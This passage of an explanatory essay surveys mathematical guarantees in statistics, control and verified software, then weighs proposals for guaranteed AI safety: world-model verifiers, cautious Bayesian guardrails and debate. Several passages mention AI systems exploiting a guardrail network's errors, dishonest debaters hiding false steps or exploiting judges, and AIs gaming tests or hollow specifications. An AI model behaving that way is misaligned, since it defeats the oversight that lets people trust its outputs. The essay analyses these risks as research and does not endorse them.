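Even so, many users found the noise unacceptable. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise from all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must now publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) mentions concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and trusted. But it also says the permitted methods can reduce the detail for small areas and groups. The Census Project (2026), a coalition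 of data users, complained in September that the order had indefinitely delayed new results from the American Community Survey. Desfontaines expects future releases to be either much less useful or unsafe.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any existing model. Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and on ten past deliveries its errors, in minutes and sorted by size, were

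1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 20.

These are the calibration scores. For a target coverage of 80%, the method multiplies 0.8 by 11 (one more than the number of scores) and rounds up to 9. The ninth score is 12, so a prediction of 30 minutes becomes a range from 18 to 42.

The short proof assumes that the ten old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the eleven errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from first to eleventh. It falls within the margin if it is among the nine smallest, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. For 95% coverage, the rule would set the margin at the eleventh smallest of the ten old errors, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is enough.

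This argument holds even for a poor model, though its margin will be wide. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested a monitoring system for AI models and found that coverage stayed near the target even when the models' own confidence was badly wrong.

But the 82% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new deliveries. The formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) implies a 15% chance that a particular set of ten scores gives less than 70% coverage. More scores reduce this risk, but they don't guarantee coverage within subgroups. A method can meet a 90% guarantee while always covering 90% of customers and never covering the other 10%.

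Exchangeability is an assumption about the data, and it can fail badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for detecting kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on data like those used for calibration. On a different set of hospital records, coverage was 21% to 25%.

The Washington Post used conformal prediction on election night in 2020 to put ranges around its estimates of the uncounted vote. The deployment was brief, and counties that report early may differ from those that report late. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a stronger guarantee than average coverage, one that keeps the share of misses below a limit throughout every run, requires larger prediction sets even if the operator knows the true probabilities exactly.

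### A monitor and a simple backup

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, guarantees safety without a proof about the main controller. At every step, a monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next step. If it could not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart at up to 4 metres per second, and the brakes can always slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. The cart then needs at most 4 metres to stop. A monitor checks the distance to obstacles every 0.1 seconds, and the cart can travel 0.4 metres between checks, so the monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 4.4 metres away. If the brakes, distance sensor and monitor work as assumed, the cart never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the learned controller does. This is the same idea as recursive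 feasibility in model predictive control (MPC), where a safe plan always remains available.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters works in a similar way, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls up and hands control back. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student pilot had lost consciousness in a dive and was less than four seconds from impact. The system rolled the aircraft upright, put it into a 5 G climb and levelled it off.

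The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These figures come from engineering and experience rather than a theorem, which would need premises about the terrain map and the aircraft's ability to climb. An Air Force test unit still tests fixes for problems found in the field.

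The idea took a long time to reach ordinary squadrons. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, notes that a prototype worked in the 1980s, but operational aircraft lacked the data storage for it. The prospect of saving money by preventing accidents finally persuaded the Pentagon, nearly 30 years after the system was developed.

### Verified software

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Its developers proved that the C code does exactly what a formal specification describes, and a computer checked every step. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, gives these figures:

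| | |
|---|---|
| Verified C code | 7,500 lines |
| Unverified C code for starting up | 1,200 lines |
| Unverified assembly code | 600 lines |
| Proof, written by hand | 200,000 lines |
| Total effort, including design and new research | about 25 person-years |

The proof has about 27 lines for each verified line of code. At the same rate of work, verifying a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years.

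The first proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. According to slides from NICTA (2014), the team's institute, the team had by then removed the assumption about the compiler by extending the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, and had also proved that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality. The two billion devices mentioned in the slides ran seL4's predecessor, which had no such proof.

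CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the program it produces behaves like the source code. seL4's website quotes results from a test in which researchers fed random programs to many compilers. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong output code, despite spending about six years of processor time on CompCert.

### Certified image classifiers

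An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against this for networks of any size. It classifies an image by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to each of many copies, running the network on each copy and returning the most common answer.

Suppose the winning answer has probability p. If an attacker changes the image by a distance r (the square root of the summed squared changes), that probability can fall at most to

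Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer therefore can't change while this stays above 1/2, which means for any r below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that no change within the radius can make it mislabel. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A group led by Nicholas Carlini raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove noise from the noisy copies of each image before classifying them.

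A radius of 0.5 is very small. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1. If the allowed change is spread evenly, each value can move by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value there by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 17.

The standard procedure also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the result of the sampling and calibrating those predictions with conformal prediction. This is much faster for each new image, but the guarantee then also depends on exchangeability.

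*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reports 81% certified accuracy at a radius where the best earlier method had 29%. The radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. A certificate calculated from the approximation covers the real network only if the approximation's error is also bounded.

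### What the survivors share

Several explanations for why these guarantees lasted seem plausible, but none fits every case.

| | Premise mainly about the computation | Designer supplies the randomness | Cheap to check in use | Leaves the main system unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Accounting yes, code no | No |
| Conformal prediction | No | Only with random sampling | Yes | Yes |
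| Auto GCAS | No | No randomness | Yes | Yes |
| seL4 and CompCert | Yes | No randomness | Yes, after the proof exists | Not applicable |
| Randomised smoothing | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The first column best separates guarantees that hold as stated from those that hold only sometimes. Designers can inspect a program, and when Wang and colleagues found a gap between proof and code, they could close it by correcting one or the other. A hospital can't make its patients match the calibration data. Seagate's disk drives are a partial exception because their guarantee depends on physical uncertainty, but a manufacturer of millions of nearly identical parts can measure that uncertainty unusually well.

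Supplying the randomness is one way to get such a premise, which is why websites that explore at random can use importance sampling. The verified programs show that it isn't the only way.

Leaving the main system unchanged mainly limits how much performance is lost. Auto GCAS does not hinder a pilot on a normal flight, while private training makes every answer of a language model somewhat worse. But a wrapper can still be useless if the system inside it was not prepared for it. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, smoothing with one type of noise certified 70% of images at the smallest radius if the network had trained on noisy images, and 10% if it had not, which is no better than guessing.

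Legal pressure only partly explains why these guarantees were used. The law required the Census Bureau to protect confidentiality, but not to use differential privacy, and an administrative order was enough to end its use. Google itself set the requirement for its keyboard. In civil aviation, certification has even helped keep older control laws in place. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, said in Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* that using it is always a policy decision, not a technical one.

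How much a guarantee covers may matter as much as any of these factors. The theorems for offline learning and preference training bound how far a policy falls short of the best one, so they need premises about everything that affects performance. Differential privacy bounds only the influence of one record, regardless of the model's accuracy. Auto GCAS keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground and leaves the mission to the pilot. With both differential privacy and Auto GCAS, people rely on ordinary testing for everything else they want from the system.

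## Proposals for guaranteed AI safety set against this record

Several groups of researchers want guarantees for AI systems far more capable than disk-drive controllers or keyboard next-word models. Guaranteed Safe AI would check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world before they take effect. Bayesian cautious agents would weigh many theories of the world and plan for the worst of the plausible ones. Debate would have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, under rules that let the honest side win.

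| | Guaranteed Safe AI | Bayesian cautious agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | Everything the world model allows | Theories that remain probable enough, given the data | Every strategy open to a dishonest debater |
| Who checks the premises | Experts who audit the model and specification | Nobody can confirm that the true theory is on the list | Researchers who test judges and trained debaters |
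| What must be computed | A proof, or a bound on the probability of harm | The probability of every theory, and the worst case | A near-optimal strategy, found by training |
| Performance given up | Safe outputs that the verifier can't prove safe | New actions, including harmless ones | Questions that don't break down into parts a person can judge |

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

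Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect everything that matters for safety.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a collision risk below some level.
- The verifier produces a proof that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least a bound on the probability that they don't.

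The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee covers only outputs that pass the verifier.

Each part has several levels. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Verification ranges from no quantitative check to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verification levels give strong guarantees.

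People are too complicated to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities. The verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour in the set. This is worst-case design with an uncertainty set, and as usual it makes the system overly cautious. Suppose a robot needs one second to stop and the model allows any pedestrian to start running at 5 metres per second in any direction. The robot then has to stay at least 5 metres from everyone, so it can't enter a busy shop.

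The model may also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 99% after ten steps but only 37% after 1,000. One remedy in the paper is to approve the AI for a limited time, after which it must pass the verifier again or switch to a safe mode. The value of ε still has to come from knowledge of the world, not from the proof.

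Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by optimizing further. A learned reward with no upper limit always gives the AI an incentive to score higher, including by exploiting any gap between what the designers wrote and what they meant.

### Does the difficulty just move?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI agree and reply that they want proofs about outputs, not about the network. This meets the objection, but it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the world model.

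The main objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks the approach has moved the problem without solving it, and would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Defenders reply that the model must be sound but need not be complete. A model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers use the same idea in robust control when they draw a disk around all the plausible responses of a plant. How loose the bounds must be depends on the subject. Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound model of human psychology that still rules anything out. A model in which any message might persuade any reader of anything is sound, but the verifier would reject every message.

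Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan only has to work once, while a guarantee has to cover every way an approved output could do harm.

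The most concrete dispute between the two sides is about DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and simulating a whole body would also require measurements of its starting state that nobody can make.

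Defenders reply that a bound needs much less data than an exact prediction. For example, a verifier could check only whether a sequence encodes any protein that might help a virus enter human cells. This test would reject some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin. An easier target, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention, is a machine that provably can't make listed pathogens. The proof would mainly concern the machine, but someone would still have to make sure the list was right.

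Another objection is that a buyer with a valid proof can't easily tell whether the proof describes the actual machine, which may have a hidden defect or a back door. Defenders suggest cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, but the buyer would then have to trust that hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds also expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so the risks of unverified systems would remain. Defenders largely accept this limit. They recommend the approach for subjects with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Critics complain that advocates use general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees matter but closed domains to argue that they are feasible. The complaint seems fair, since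 the 2024 paper's examples include household robots and an AI that stabilises the climate.

### What the British programme now funds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed the idea with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper, now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

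In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million for that work went into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

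ARIA then cancelled its second call for applications to physical systems. The call was part of an effort to show that a gatekeeper greatly reduces risk compared with open access to a chatbot. ARIA had thought high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it says rapid progress has proved this wrong. Projects from the first call are continuing to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

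Funding for applications now goes first to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects run in eight-week sprints, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA (2026) describes the goal in its call for proposals as mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification.

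Theoretical work on world models also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing languages for writing these models and "proof certificates", which are quickly checkable arguments that a controller meets its specification in a given world model. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann hopes to move into physical systems as the tools mature.

ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks as its reasons for moving to new applications, and does not say that world modelling failed. But the new applications, like many of the guarantees that held at scale, depend mainly on assumptions about computation, and much less on assumptions about grids or patients.

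### An agent that respects precedent

Nobody has to write the world model by hand if an agent can learn one and stay cautious about what it hasn't learned. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent. It starts with a list of candidate world models, possibly infinite, and a prior probability for each. At every step it does the following:

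1. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
2. Collect the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case return over these models.
4. Compare that return with an estimate of what a trusted mentor, such as a person, would achieve. If the mentor's estimate is higher by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero, let the mentor choose the action.

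The safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, even one that the designers can't describe. The proof uses an altered copy of the true model in which every reward after E is zero. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so no data gathered before then can favor the true model over the altered one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays in the agent's set of models, and any action that causes E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor.

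A KL penalty can fail because a predictor can't rule out a variant of itself that behaves differently after some new event. This proof uses similar variants, but here they make the agent safer because it prepares for the worst of them.

If w is the prior probability of the altered model, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk, β must be 0.99999999, and the agent has to guard against every model with a probability above one in a hundred million. The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones, so such an agent also avoids harmless novelties.

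The cautious agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. In one example where it can do better than the mentor, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter don't show how long any of this takes, and they know of no finite-time performance bound for environments this general.

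The theorem assumes, among other things, that the true model is on the list and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent's models must also be able to recognise E with the computing resources they have. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, and offer the agent as inspiration for approximations.

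### A guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) puts the pessimism into a separate guardrail, which blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail ranks its theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates the probability of harm as the highest probability under any theory it has kept.

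| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% |

In this invented example, the estimate is 2% if α is 0.1, 40% if α is 0.05 and 90% if α is 0.01. The average over all four theories is 6.2%.

The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. This holds even if the data are not independent. If the data are independent and come from a fixed source, the guardrail can use just the theory with the largest product of the two columns, which here is Theory 3. That estimate is also never too low once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

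Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a game with ten slot machines, any of which explodes if it pays out too much. The average payouts depend on a hidden list of numbers, which has 1,024 equally likely candidates. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α to be below about 0.00005, even in this tiny problem.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. For values in between, the guardrail performed roughly like one that uses the plain average over theories. So the settings that worked reasonably well were far from those the theorem covers.

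A bound on the risk of each action also allows a much higher risk over a whole game. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in a full game of 25 actions is 93%.

One use of the theorem is to guard against tampering with records. Suppose that harm depends on what actually happens under one theory, and on what the records show under another. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the records is itself a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

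Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to assign probabilities to harms described in ordinary language. A practical guardrail would also need a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit that network's errors. Reward ensembles failed in a similar way when all their members scored the same flaws too highly.

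In 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a broader plan for an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its estimates of harm could serve as a guardrail for other systems. It would need good approximations of the same kind of probabilities, so it faces many of the same problems.

### Proofs about debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that people can't answer unaided. Suppose a debater gives a wrong total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers. The opponent asks for the total of each half. If the two totals add up to the one the debater first gave, at least one of them must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong half and asks again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

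The theory generalises this example. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

Perfect play in a debate may require enormous computation. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that can use exponentially more. These rules apply to questions that a moderately long computation could answer with some help from human judgement.

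A dishonest debater can still try to split an argument so that neither side can find the false part. If exactly one half were wrong each time and the opponent in the example had to guess which, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times would be about one in a million. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed new rules that avoid this problem under a stability assumption, which roughly requires that small errors in judging the parts don't change the overall answer.

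All these theorems are about strategies in a game. To apply one to a trained model, developers need further assumptions, which Marie Buhl and colleagues set out in 2025 in a sketch of a safety case based on debate:

- Training has made the system good at the game.
- Being good at the game means giving mostly honest answers.
- The system stays about as honest after deployment.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

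Training by gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the system finds a near-optimal strategy. The human judge is another weak point, because the theory needs reliable answers to the small questions at the end of a debate. A debater trained to win has an incentive to find questions that people systematically get wrong, much as policies have learned to exploit reward models. Researchers can look for such mistakes in experiments but can't prove that none exist. Because of the last assumption, the argument doesn't cover uses where one bad answer could be catastrophic.

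### What machine-written proofs change

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and is 85 times as long as the handwritten proof of seL4.

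In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described the specialised labour behind such proofs as a very high burden, and suggested that AI could take over much of it. AI has now done so in mathematics, and ARIA's eight projects are testing how far this extends to production software. Nobody has to read the millions of lines, because the program that checks them can be as short as a few hundred lines, by Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate.

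People still have to read the statement of a safety theorem, even if they don't read its proof. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means even without a proof. A theorem about the safety of a power grid would have to describe the grid, its customers and the weather. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

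Even a short specification can be wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

Proof is a better training signal than a few tests. An AI can pass five tests by memorising the expected outputs, but that won't work if it has to prove that the program meets its specification for every input. Dalrymple therefore expects proof checkers to be much harder to exploit than tests. However, a program that provably meets its specification may still not do what the developer wanted.

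If proofs took less work to produce, some guarantees in control could also become practical again. A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy that always falls as a system moves, and finding one proves that the system settles down. These functions are often hard to find but much easier to check, so under Ammann's programme, AI would search for them and a small, trusted program would check them. In model predictive control, the same approach might produce the terminal sets that are now too hard to compute for large plants.

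AI may find proofs with smaller constants, but many of the vacuous bounds would remain. Smaller constants would help in cases such as certainty equivalence, where the theorem covers only tiny errors although the method tolerates much larger ones. But a better proof cannot remove the need for data where researchers have proved that no method can succeed with substantially less, as in the hardest tabular problems of offline learning.

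### Whether the earlier history carries over

The best argument that guaranteed AI safety won't repeat this record is that AI agents could do much of the labour that guarantees used to require, from maintaining complex controllers in process plants to verifying flight controls. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost per system to fall, because developers can check many new systems against the same specification with the same tools.

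Guaranteed Safe AI also promises less than the theorems for offline learning did. Like differential privacy and automatic ground-collision avoidance, it only limits harm.

Society may also accept more conservatism if a failure could be catastrophic. Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI to aircraft and nuclear plants, and point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because bridge engineers also rely on tests and safety margins.

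The best argument that this history applies to guaranteed AI safety comes from control engineering, where the computation has already become easy. Designers have been able to solve the H-infinity problem since the late 1980s, yet most of the process industry never adopted the method. Some of the obstacles were costs and skills, which AI could reduce. But someone also had to decide how wrong the model might be, and faster computation didn't settle that.

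Other fields have similar gaps. Offline learners lack data about actions nobody has tried, and preference training lacks a correct measure of what people want. More capable AI can help by suggesting missing cases or finding counterexamples to a draft specification. But it will also search more thoroughly for outputs that satisfy the specification while defeating its purpose.

The case that these proposals will fare better than earlier methods with worst-case guarantees is strong for software, where the proof is about the program itself. It is much weaker for systems whose safety depends on how people, economies or living cells respond. Critics have asked for a demonstration project, and ARIA's cancelled funding call would have supported attempts at one in the physical world.
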